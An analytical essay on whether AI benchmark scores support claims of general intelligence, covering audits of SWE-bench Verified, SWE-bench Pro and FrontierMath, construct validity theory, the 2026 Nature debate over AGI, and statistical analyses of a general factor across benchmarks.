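OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led the company to abandon that test. The benchmark has 500 tasks, and OpenAI audited the 138 that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), which is 16.4% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362.

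In 49 of the faulty tasks, the tests were too strict. One task asked for an improvement to a tool that draws diagrams of code. Its tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In 26 more, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks as written, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best published score, 80.9%, was already close to that. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned roughly which version of the software had introduced it. On a 500-task benchmark, 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, and the best score had risen by 6 points in the previous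 six months. Solving such tasks from memory could therefore account for the rise, though this doesn't prove that it did.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best pass rate on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while software engineers, five per task, judged 249 (34.1%) broken. After the audit, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro.

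A pass rate of 80.3% means about 587 passes. The agents counted only 531 sound tasks, and the engineers counted 482. At least 56 passes must therefore have come from broken tasks, or at least 105 if the engineers were right. Some of these tasks had tests that an incomplete repair could pass. In 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, this was the fault the engineers chose most often. In other broken tasks, the model may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement.

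FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had even more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. According to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12. The errors had mostly made scores too low. Backlist's AI news digest *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* says the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

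*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), an essay that argues AGI is impossible, holds that recent audits seriously undermine the case from benchmarks. The audits of these three tests support only part of that, because they show that nobody should base a claim on a difference of a few percentage points or on how close a score is to 100%. But where graders had rejected correct answers, the systems had done better than their scores suggested.

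Broken tasks cannot explain all of the progress either. Even if all 249 counted as passes at the end of the eight months, the best model must also have passed sound tasks making up 46.2% of SWE-bench Pro. At the start, the figure was at most 23.3%. Success on sound tasks therefore at least nearly doubled, although some of that gain could still come from memorization.

### Whether the items represent the tasks in the claim

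All the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 open-source Python projects. Software engineers also design systems, talk to clients and work in other languages. Suppose repairs like those in the benchmark make up 30% of an engineer's work and a model completes 90% of them. Its success rate for the whole job could be from 27%, if it fails at everything else, to 97%, if it succeeds at everything else. Testing it on thousands more repairs would make the 90% estimate more precise but barely narrow that range.

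Raji and colleagues made this objection to AI benchmarks in general in 2021. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) summarizes their objection as being that broad claims about benchmarks routinely go beyond the particular tasks used to build them. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) adapts the 2021 paper's definition of a benchmark as a combination of test data and scoring methods "conceptualised as representing" certain tasks or capabilities. On this definition, a set of questions about law becomes a test of legal skill because a research community treats it as one. Showing that it measures legal skill requires separate evidence.

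*Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review by Bean and colleagues, suggests that such evidence is often thin. Reynolds notes that it documents weaknesses in construct validity across 445 language-model benchmarks. A benchmark with such a weakness may still measure what it is meant to, but its makers have not shown that it does. Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications and found similar complaints in fields from cybersecurity to sociology. But they chose works that criticize benchmarks, so their review is a better guide to what kinds of faults exist than to how common they are.

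RE-Bench consists of seven machine-learning assignments meant to test whether models can serve as AI researchers. Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, objects that the assignments are small, clearly defined and separate from one another, unlike most research. Models and people could also submit preliminary solutions and see their scores. People could make little use of this in the eight hours available, but models could try many slightly different solutions and keep the best.

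Items may not even represent other questions of the same type. SciEval, a science benchmark, includes physics questions that a program generates afresh. GPT-4 answered 65% of the public physics questions correctly but only 26% of the new ones. Fodor attributes the gap to contamination. Newer models may do much better, but no one could have detected the problem from GPT-4's score on the public questions alone.

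A model's success on a question can also depend on how the question is worded. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that benchmark makers choose which questions to ask but usually write only one wording of each. If a model answers that wording correctly but would miss half of the other natural wordings, it still gets full marks. People also misread questions, but Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems are more systematically sensitive to phrasing, so their errors may not cancel out over a long test.

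### Construct validity and the named capability

A system's score on even a fair sample of mathematics problems does not show how it solves them. Leaderboard headings such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" name constructs, which nobody can observe directly. In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct gets its meaning from a network of predictions about tasks, mental processes and results outside the test, and not only from the observations researchers use to detect it. If a test measures mathematical reasoning, for example, high scorers should also write better proofs, and adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem should not change their answers. Each prediction that succeeds gives more reason to believe that the test measures reasoning.

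Samuel Messick (1995) combined the kinds of evidence into one judgment about what a score means and how people may use it. Reynolds lists five kinds, which would apply to a mathematics benchmark roughly as follows.

| Kind of evidence | What a researcher could check |
|---|---|
| Content | Whether the problems cover the branches of mathematics in the claim |
| Response processes | Whether the model works out its answers, or recalls or guesses them |
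| Internal structure | Whether systems that solve one algebra problem tend to solve the others |
| Relations with other measures | Whether high scorers also write better proofs |
| Consequences | What happens when people choose a research assistant by its score |

Michael Kane (2013) treats validity as a property of a particular interpretation or use of a test score, not of the test itself. He added a procedure in which whoever proposes an interpretation should write it out as a series of inferences and support each one, with more support for more ambitious claims. Strong evidence for one step cannot make up for a weakness in another. The four premises above form an argument of this kind, so a careful study of contamination strengthens the first premise but does not support the third.

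Much of the dispute about AI concerns response processes, especially the difference between performance and competence. Performance is what a system does on a given occasion, and competence is the lasting ability that would explain it. Performance can understate or overstate competence. A tired accountant may add up a column wrongly, and a student who knows no chemistry may pick the right option by luck.

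Jo and Wilson describe a model from educational testing that puts numbers on both. It gives each question a slip rate, the chance of a wrong answer from someone with all the necessary skills, and a guess rate, the chance of a right answer from someone without them. The guess rate includes shortcuts as well as luck. Suppose a system scores 80% and slips on 10% of the questions for which it has the skills:

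0.80 = 0.90 × p + g × (1 − p)

Suppose a system scores 80% on a test. It has the skills the test is supposed to measure for a share p of the questions, and it answers 90% of those correctly. It guesses on the rest and is right at a rate g, so 0.9p + g(1 − p) = 0.8. If g is 25%, as on a four-option test, p is about 85%. If shortcuts raise g to 60%, p falls to 67%. If they raise it to 80%, p is zero, and the system could have earned its entire score without the skills. A reader who sees only the score cannot tell which case applies.

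Even the choice of statistical model affects the answer. Most benchmarks average the marks, which treats every question as equally informative. Item response theory, a method that test makers use for many standardized exams, estimates a person's ability from which questions they got right:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − b))

- θ (theta) is the ability of the person or system.
- b is the difficulty of the question.
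- a measures how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones.

Suppose a test has two questions with b = 0, one sharper (a = 2) than the other (a = 1). A system that gets only the sharper question right scores 50%, and so does a system that gets only the other right. The ability that makes each system's answers most probable is about +0.42 for the first and −0.42 for the second. Jo and Wilson argue that anyone who reports a score as a capability has already adopted some theory of capability and should state it. They don't claim that either method is correct.

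Fodor thinks the evidence suggests that language models use shortcuts to succeed on benchmarks. FrontierMath says its problems "demand deep theoretical understanding". Fodor notes that this may be true for people but is an open question for language models. The benchmark also checks only the final answer. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, human experts did about four times as well as non-experts on the hardest questions and twice as well on the easier ones, while language models scored about the same on both sets. Models also beat human experts at predicting the results of neuroscience studies from their abstracts. Other researchers then trained models on neuroscience articles with the letters in reverse order, and those models did slightly better still.

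The reversed-text experiment is strong evidence that models can make such predictions without reading as a person does. The GPQA result is more ambiguous. A question may be hard for people because it depends on an obscure fact, and a system trained on almost everything written would answer it as easily as the others. That would still be competence, though of an unusual kind. Some of Fodor's other evidence comes from models such as BERT and early versions of ChatGPT, which are far less capable than today's systems.

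A difference in process matters most when it leads to different results in other cases. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus) describes a comparison in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings. Someone who had compared the two only on clear cases would have poorly predicted how the models behaved on unclear ones.

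### Goodman's problem and the step to new tasks

The fourth premise is that success on past cases will extend to untested ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1955 why this inference is difficult even when the past cases are flawless. Every emerald examined so far is green, which supports the claim that all emeralds are green. Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are either examined before a certain future date and green, or first examined after it and blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue, so the same observations fit the claim that all emeralds are grue equally well. But the two claims imply different colors for the first emerald examined after that date.

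Nobody seriously expects blue emeralds, but Reynolds points out that benchmark results have far more plausible rival descriptions. For example, a model might answer 90% of a set of legal questions, each of which comes with the relevant documents.

| Description of the ability | More questions of the same kind | A request to find and apply current law |
|---|---|---|
| General legal reasoning | Should succeed | Should succeed |
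| Answering questions from documents in front of it | Should succeed | May fail to find the right documents |
| Recognizing patterns in familiar sources | Should succeed if the sources are familiar | May fail if the law is new |

A thousand more questions with documents attached would not help researchers choose between the first two descriptions, and adding more subjects may not help either. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning may have a general ability, or it may have a collection of skills that work only when tasks are short, static and similar to its training data. Most benchmark tasks in every subject have those features. To tell which is true, researchers must change the feature they suspect or test the cases they want to make a claim about.

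Goodman answered that people should prefer terms with a good record in past predictions, and "green" has a much better record than "grue". People have a reason to generalize from a student's exam results because "good at law" has a long record of predicting what graduates do after the exam. Such terms have a short record for AI systems, and part of it is discouraging. Systems that beat every human at chess could do almost nothing else, although chess skill in people had seemed a sign of wider intelligence.

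### Why sound studies may not form a chain

A developer might try to support the last premise with separate studies, one for each step between the benchmark and the workplace. Reynolds argues that this can fail even if every study is sound. In his invented example, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when given the documents, and in another study lawyers catch 99% of the made-up citations in a research tool's drafts. These results do not show that the tool's memos are reliable once a lawyer has checked them. If the tool fails to find an essential case for 20% of requests, and nothing in the draft reveals the omission, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both results are true. Neither study measured such omissions, because the benchmark did not require the model to search and the lawyers were looking only for false citations.

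Reynolds recommends comparing five things whenever an argument connects two studies: the system tested, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. In this example, nearly all of them differ, even though the phrase "legal work" is applied to both studies.

Studies can also match on all five points and still give a wrong prediction when combined. In Reynolds's second example, suppose a high-scoring system produces 10 defects in 100 drafts, a low-scoring one produces 40, and reviewers catch 90% of the defects overall. Applying that rate to each system predicts that 1 defect will remain in the first system's drafts and 4 in the second's. But suppose the weaker system's defects are all obvious, so reviewers catch all 40, while half of the stronger system's are subtle, so reviewers catch only 5 of the 10. The overall rate is still 45 out of 50, or 90%, but 5 defects remain in the stronger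 system's drafts and none in the weaker system's. The high-scoring system is the better drafter, as the benchmark indicated, but the lawyers would have ended up with worse memos if they had chosen it.

Reynolds accepts that Kane's approach has room for his point, but he adds to the old rule that a chain is as strong as its weakest link by requiring somebody to check first that the links join at all. This matters in AI because a developer runs the benchmark, another company builds the product and a third measures what happens in its offices. A series of studies can still lead to a broad conclusion if each one tests the cases that the previous one was about and keeps track of the remaining uncertainty.

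A firm can also test the tool without relying on this chain of premises, by sampling its own requests and measuring defects in the final memos. A low defect rate could justify using the tool for those requests whether or not the model has general legal ability, so it would not confirm the developer's broader claim.

### Evidence from work outside the benchmarks

Legal research offers a real example of a failed link. Companies advertised research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew their answers from trusted legal databases. Magesh and colleagues tested this claim in a preregistered study, reported by Reynolds. Tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters each gave false information for more than 17% of queries, and Thomson Reuters' tool also gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. A good database did not guarantee good answers, and nobody could have learned this by inspecting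 the database.

In mathematics, success on tests has carried over much better. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers posted before peer review) acknowledged using AI in April 2026, and 25% did in August. Six percent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. The same year, mathematicians released a second batch of First Proof problems. The best model got six or seven of the ten basically right, according to *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026).

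The preprint figures are a rough measure. Some authors may have used AI only to polish their English, and acknowledgments of AI may have grown faster than its use. But contamination is unlikely to explain a substantial contribution to new research, because the model could not have memorized a result that did not yet exist. The figures are good evidence that mathematical ability on benchmarks extends to some real mathematics. People presumably still chose most of the problems and checked the results, and they can often check an answer conclusively in mathematics, which is unusual among fields.

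Quattrociocchi and colleagues find weak economic results hard to reconcile with general intelligence. They cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that automation with AI will raise total productivity by no more than 0.66% in ten years, and a report that only a minority of firms get meaningful financial returns from AI. But Acemoglu's figure is a forecast, and both sources predate the strongest current systems. Slow returns also have other possible causes, including cost, regulation and the time firms need to reorganize. Weak economic results are therefore stronger evidence that AI has not yet transformed work than that it cannot do the work.

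### The case for crediting AI with general intelligence

The four premises, applied strictly, are hard to establish for people too. A law graduate's exam may have contained faulty questions, she practiced on old papers, and no client was present, but employers still conclude that she can reason about law. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks used this comparison with people as the basis for their February 2026 comment in *Nature*, which argued that current language models are generally intelligent by reasonable standards.

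Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the central passages. Chen and colleagues observe that people infer each other's understanding from behavior, conversation and problem solving, without looking inside anyone's head. No single test is decisive, but "evidence accumulates". They think the same should apply to machines, and that people often credit each other with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models have provided. They also deny that there is an exact threshold, since people can recognize without one that humans clearly have general intelligence and a pocket calculator clearly doesn't.

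Johnson, in an article for the University of California, describes the three levels of evidence that they consider:

- The Turing-test level requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert level requires gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

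Chen and colleagues conclude that leading models have reached the first two. They don't require the third, because hardly any people would pass. They also don't require perfection, since no human knows everything, or reliability, since people have false memories and biases. They argue that intelligence doesn't depend on movement, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. Models learn from far more data than children do, but Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

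This argument is stronger than an appeal to any one benchmark. An audit may explain away a coding result, and a shortcut may explain a science result, but a skeptic who explains every success separately ends up with a long list of special skills. That list fits everything the model has done but predicts little about the next task. The hypothesis of general ability predicts that the model will do reasonably well on the next task, and it gains support each time the model does. Success across many tasks is therefore some evidence of general ability, unless one alternative explanation could account for all the successes.

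Several philosophers responded on Daily Nous that the comparison with people is unfair in the other direction. Tim Maudlin pointed out that an enormous look-up table, with a stored reply for every possible message, could in principle answer like a person without having any intelligence. People should therefore consider how engineers built and trained a model when they interpret its answers, just as they should treat an exam result as weaker evidence of what a student knows if the student had a phone.

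Maudlin's example shows that good answers do not logically guarantee intelligence, but not that current models resemble the table. No one could store replies to problems that nobody has written yet, so success on held-out tasks is strong evidence against simple look-up. It is weaker evidence against subtler shortcuts, so the design of those tasks matters.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that researchers don't fully understand the mechanisms of the human mind, but they do know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain what the models do, without adding understanding or intelligence. To establish AGI, in his view, someone would have to show that a system's behavior goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

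This sets a standard that no machine could meet, since a machine's behavior always results from its mechanism. It might also exclude people if neuroscientists ever finished explaining the brain. Vannacci could reply that people's intelligence needs no proof, because the concept comes from them. Even so, "it predicts text" describes a procedure and doesn't explain why one prediction is a correct proof and another is nonsense. Bergen, who co-wrote the comment, concedes that researchers do not know why these systems succeed. This weakens Vannacci's claim to have a sufficient explanation. It also weakens the comment, because it is harder to predict where the abilities will stop without knowing how they arose.

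Quattrociocchi and colleagues published their own reply in *Nature*, and *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* is a longer version of it. They accuse Chen and colleagues of weakening the meaning of AGI, which originally stood for flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar conditions. They say current models fall short of that standard because they lack lasting goals, struggle with long tasks and depend on people to set up and correct their work. They are right that flexibility was central to the early definitions, but those definitions, including the formula by Legg and Hutter that they cite, set no threshold for a system to meet.

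Daniel Story, another Daily Nous reader, found a problem within the comment. It defines AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can, but when critics object that some of those tasks involve controlling a body, it dismisses the objection as bias in favor of humans. Story replied that the definition itself had made humans the standard. The dispute therefore returns to the choice of definition. Chen and colleagues make a strong case that broad success justifies some attribution of general intelligence. They do much less to show that current models can do almost everything on their own list, and the tasks most in doubt, such as remembering and learning over months of work, are missing from their description of the expert level.

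### Whether reliable rankings rescue the argument

A more modest defense relies only on the order of the scores. If benchmarks consistently rank the better of two systems higher, as the ImageNet experiments suggested, a steady series of new top-ranked systems would still show real progress. The FrontierMath correction is consistent with this view, since errors in 42% of the problems lowered the scores but left the rankings broadly similar, presumably because a wrong answer key penalizes every system that solves the problem.

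The defense is weaker where an error helps some systems more than others. A model that saw a benchmark's solutions in training has an advantage over one that did not. Reynolds also cites a study by Jung and colleagues, who gave language models psychological questionnaires designed for people and then observed the models in matching practical situations. The models' ranking on the questionnaires did not match their ranking by behavior, and for sexism and racism the two rankings ran in opposite directions. The result shows that a fairly consistent measure can still rank systems wrongly on what it is supposed to measure, although these questionnaires concern attitudes rather than skill.

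Even a perfect ranking of AI systems would not show whether any of them is AGI, just as the fastest of ten swimmers may still be unable to cross the English Channel. To use a ranking as evidence of AGI, researchers would have to include people in it, as Morris and colleagues require when they compare systems with percentiles of skilled adults. Errors in the benchmark would then have to affect people and machines equally. An overly strict test penalizes human programmers and models about equally, but only the models are likely to have been trained on the solutions to thousands of old tasks. A ranking of models against each other can therefore be accurate despite errors that would make a comparison with people misleading.

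## Whether scores on many tests reveal one general ability

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, even when the benchmarks appear to have little in common. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, compared 17 tests in *benchmark correlations* and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. A value of 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order, and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. The median was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. This kind of agreement is harder to dismiss than a result on one test, which may rank systems wrongly on the ability it names. It is the best statistical evidence that AI systems have some general ability, although part of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost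 any test.

### How a general factor comes out of a table of scores

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, traces the argument to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904, Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single "general intelligence", or g, as the reason. Researchers now look for such a factor in AI systems in roughly the same way:

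1. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each system and a column for each test.
2. They rescale the columns so that every test has the same average and the same spread.
3. They calculate the correlation between every pair of tests.
4. They find the weighted sum of the tests on which the systems differ most. This is the first component, and it serves as a general score.
5. They calculate how much of all the variation between systems the first component accounts for.

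Strictly speaking, these steps describe principal component analysis. Factor analysis is a closely related method that sets aside the variation unique to each test before identifying the variation the tests share.

If every pair of K tests has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K. For four tests, a correlation of 0.9 gives 92.5% and a correlation of 0.5 gives 62.5%. The percentage means little without the number of tests, because even four uncorrelated tests give 25%.

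The general factor describes differences between systems, so it cannot be calculated for a single model. If every system scored 30 points lower on every test, the correlations and the factor would stay the same. If no system could remember yesterday's conversation, all of them would score zero on a test of that ability, and the test would drop out of the analysis because its scores did not vary. A group of weak models can therefore have a stronger general factor than a group of good ones.

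A general factor also doesn't require a general ability inside each system. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of small, unrelated skills. Imagine nine such skills and three tests, each of which adds up six of them:

| Test | Skills it uses |
|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9 |

Each of the three tests draws on six skills and shares three of them with each of the other tests. If the skills vary equally, each correlation is 0.5, about the average for human mental tests. The first component accounts for 67% of the variation, even though no skill appears in all three tests. Other psychologists have suggested that separate abilities correlate because they help each other develop. Krakauer notes that in both theories g is a statistical summary but not a cause.

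### What the studies of AI systems found

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in 591 models. For the 2024 journal version, they started with scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many of the models were near copies of one another, which could inflate the correlations, so they removed the copies in several steps. They got very similar results from larger samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models.

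The 12 tests were meant to cover reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. All 66 correlations between them were positive, with an average of 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. Part of the gap may come from better measurement, since models don't get tired and can answer thousands of questions. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was lower, at 0.63.

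The statistical model that assumed the four separate abilities gave impossible results (negative variances), so Ilić and Gignac replaced it with a model that had a general factor and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading combined. They settled on this version after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The tests were also less varied than their labels suggest. Nine of the 12 came from MMLU, three of those drew on the same set of elementary mathematics questions, and none of the 12 measured visual ability, memory or speed. Ilić and Gignac call what they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning knowledge and skills absorbed in training.

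Krakauer asked whether the factor has changed over time. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. He compared periods using four benchmarks: MMLU, grade-school mathematics, competition mathematics and short coding problems.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
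| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last group includes reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Krakauer's explanation is that developers first took the same approach, training larger models on more data, and then began to specialize.

The figure of 64% is almost no evidence for this. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models, which removes any real relation between the tests, the first component still reached 64% in about one shuffle out of 20. With only four models, chance can produce a high figure even more easily, and he accepts that the last step can't be confirmed statistically.

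The fall from 92% to 80% is better supported, and a similar fall (92% to 77%) appears when Krakauer adds GPQA Diamond as a fifth benchmark. But saturation could produce much of the same effect. Once most models score above 90% on grade-school mathematics, the remaining differences are largely noise, which doesn't correlate with scores on other tests. When Krakauer pooled the 22 models with complete scores on the four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 93% of the variance. A second component did not exceed what chance would produce in any of his tests.

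He also removed the part of each score that a model's release date predicts. The first component's share on the five benchmarks fell from 90% to 77%, so newer models being better does not fully explain the general factor.

Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs is less convincing because his method itself produces negative correlations. After he subtracted the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that improving some abilities weakens others. But when a model's scores are compared with their own average, some must be above it and others below. For five equally weighted and equally variable tests, the average remaining correlation is exactly −0.25, even if improving one ability never weakens another.

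The size of the factor also depends on which tests researchers include. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) reports a first component that explains 95.25% of the variance for 10 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Because a set of tests this narrow can produce a dominant component, such a component is not evidence of broad ability.

*Messier* (2026) covers more varied work by AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. The first component accounts for 54.8% of the variation among 55 models across five groups of benchmarks, including programming, office workflows and operating a computer screen. When the analysis treats each benchmark separately, the share falls to between 25.0% and 33.5%. These figures suggest that agents' results are much less one-dimensional than scores on written exams. They don't prove that the abilities are unrelated, because noisy or missing results can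 also lower the share.

Even two coding benchmarks can differ in how much of the variance their first component explains. *BenchScope* (2026) reports 50.5% across the tasks in SWE-bench Verified but 16.5% in BigCodeBench. Most of the smaller components also changed with the choice of models.

### One deep ability or many trained together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that would produce similar benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all.

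The history of AI has examples that resemble both narrow skill and general ability. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then beat specialized programs at many language tasks.

In Epoch AI's data, the first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. A second component, barely distinguishable from chance, separates Anthropic's Claude models from the rest. The Claude models were better at operating computers than expected from their general level, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's work on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at mathematics.

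The difference matters most for tasks that nobody has tested. A high general score is a good reason to expect success on them in the deep world, but in the contingent world it is a good reason only if the developer trained the model on something similar. A model from the contingent world could still count as AGI under a definition based on breadth if its developer had covered enough tasks.

### What the Epoch Capabilities Index can be read as

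Epoch AI turns this general dimension into a working index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) presents the underlying method, which resembles item response theory but rates whole benchmarks instead of single questions. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones.

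On a benchmark with α = 1, a model 2 units above the difficulty should score 88%, and a model 1 unit below it should score 27%. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the published scores. These values allow comparisons between two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link their tests. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

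The ECI is a reasonable guide to which of two models will do better across benchmarks like those it includes, and to roughly what a model would score on a similar benchmark it hasn't taken. Its zero point is arbitrary, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. No ECI value corresponds to AGI either, because the scale's reference points are two AI models, not people. Epoch AI also warns that a specialized model can score low despite being excellent in its field, and that developers can raise their models' scores by optimizing for particular benchmarks.

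Differences in ECI are harder to interpret. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this equality comes from the formula's S-shaped curve and the assumption that every benchmark follows the same basic curve. Other curves can fit the data about as well and give different gaps between models. The order of the models would change little, so the index is more reliable for judging which of two models is better than for judging how much better it is.

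### Whether strength in one domain can make up for failure in another

Anyone who combines scores has to decide whether a point means the same thing on each test, and whether a high score on one test may make up for a low score on another. Answering one of these questions does not answer the other.

Changing the difficulty of one test can change which system has the higher average. Suppose system P scores 80 in mathematics and 40 in memory, while system Q scores 60 and 55. P has the higher average, 60 against 57.5. If an easier memory test raises P's memory score to 60 and Q's to 85, Q leads by 72.5 to 70, although P is still better at mathematics and Q at memory. Testers can reduce this problem by converting each score into the percentage of people the system outscores, as Burnell and colleagues propose. But testers would still have to decide whether outscoring 99% of people in mathematics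 makes up for outscoring nobody in memory.

Two systems can both average 57 across ten equally weighted domains when one scores 57 in every domain and the other scores 95 in six and 0 in four. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is 57 for the first system and 0 for the second, and so is the minimum. GPT-5's results from Hendrycks and colleagues, converted to a score out of 100 in each domain, allow a comparison with real data.

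| System | Average | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 57 in all ten | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Uneven: 95 in six, 0 in four | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5: from 0 to 100 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

Which rule is right depends on the claim:

| Claim about the system | Suitable rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds at 57% of separate tasks drawn equally from all ten domains | Average | True of both invented systems |
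| It can complete jobs that need one successful step from every domain | Geometric mean | Even: about 0.4% of jobs; uneven: none |
| It has every ability to at least a certain level | Minimum | At a level of 50, even passes and uneven fails |
| It is excellent in most domains | Number of domains above a threshold | At 90, even has none and uneven has six |

The figure of 0.4% is 0.57 to the tenth power, which assumes that each score is the chance of completing a step and that the steps are independent. The geometric mean ranks systems in the same order as this product, so it suits work in which one failure ruins the result. The uneven system ranks higher under the last rule, which resembles the requirement in Levels of AGI that a system perform well on most cognitive tasks.

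*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a stricter version of the minimum. A system would reach a given level only if its worst result in each family of tasks, such as reasoning or memory, passed that family's threshold. The paper offers a theory but no data, and it does not set the thresholds.

A claim that a system can do everything an educated adult can covers every domain, so the test for it should be the system's lowest domain score rather than its average. But applying this strict minimum to people would give strange results, since a blind adult would score zero for visual processing and is obviously generally intelligent. The minimum suits the claim that a system could take over any cognitive task better than the looser claim that it has general intelligence.

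Both alternatives to the average have technical faults. The geometric mean works only if a score of zero on each test means no ability. If the uneven system scored 1 instead of 0 in its four weak domains, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 15. If the tests in those domains offered four options and the system guessed, it would score about 25 in each, and its geometric mean would be about 56, almost the same as the even system's.

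Random error biases the minimum score downward. If the even system's true level is 57 in every domain and each test has a typical error of 5 points, its lowest measured score will average about 49. A fair threshold has to allow for this. Otherwise, a system that must pass more domains will fail more often by chance.

### Generality without an underlying trait

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers can measure generality without asking whether a single ability lies behind it. They separate three assumptions that people often make together. "Generality" means that a system should do well across many tasks. "Stability" means that some fixed set of tasks can represent what matters. "Realism" means that intelligence is a real property that explains the success. They keep only generality, which they define as average performance over a range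 of tasks:

G = Σ q(t) × f(t), summed over every task t

- f(t) is how well the system does at task t, from 0 to 1.
- q(t) is how often task t occurs in the range of interest.

A system that succeeds at 90% of writing tasks and 50% of coding tasks has a generality of 0.82 if writing makes up 80% of the range, and 0.58 if coding does. The definition avoids a dispute about what intelligence is, but somebody still has to choose the tasks and their weights.

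Dhar and colleagues argue that the assumptions are independent by imagining engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains a robot only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. Another looks for a single "athletic intelligence" and finds none that fits all three sports. A third aims for good performance across all three and succeeds. The story illustrates their position but can't prove it, because they assume from the start that the sports share no such ability.

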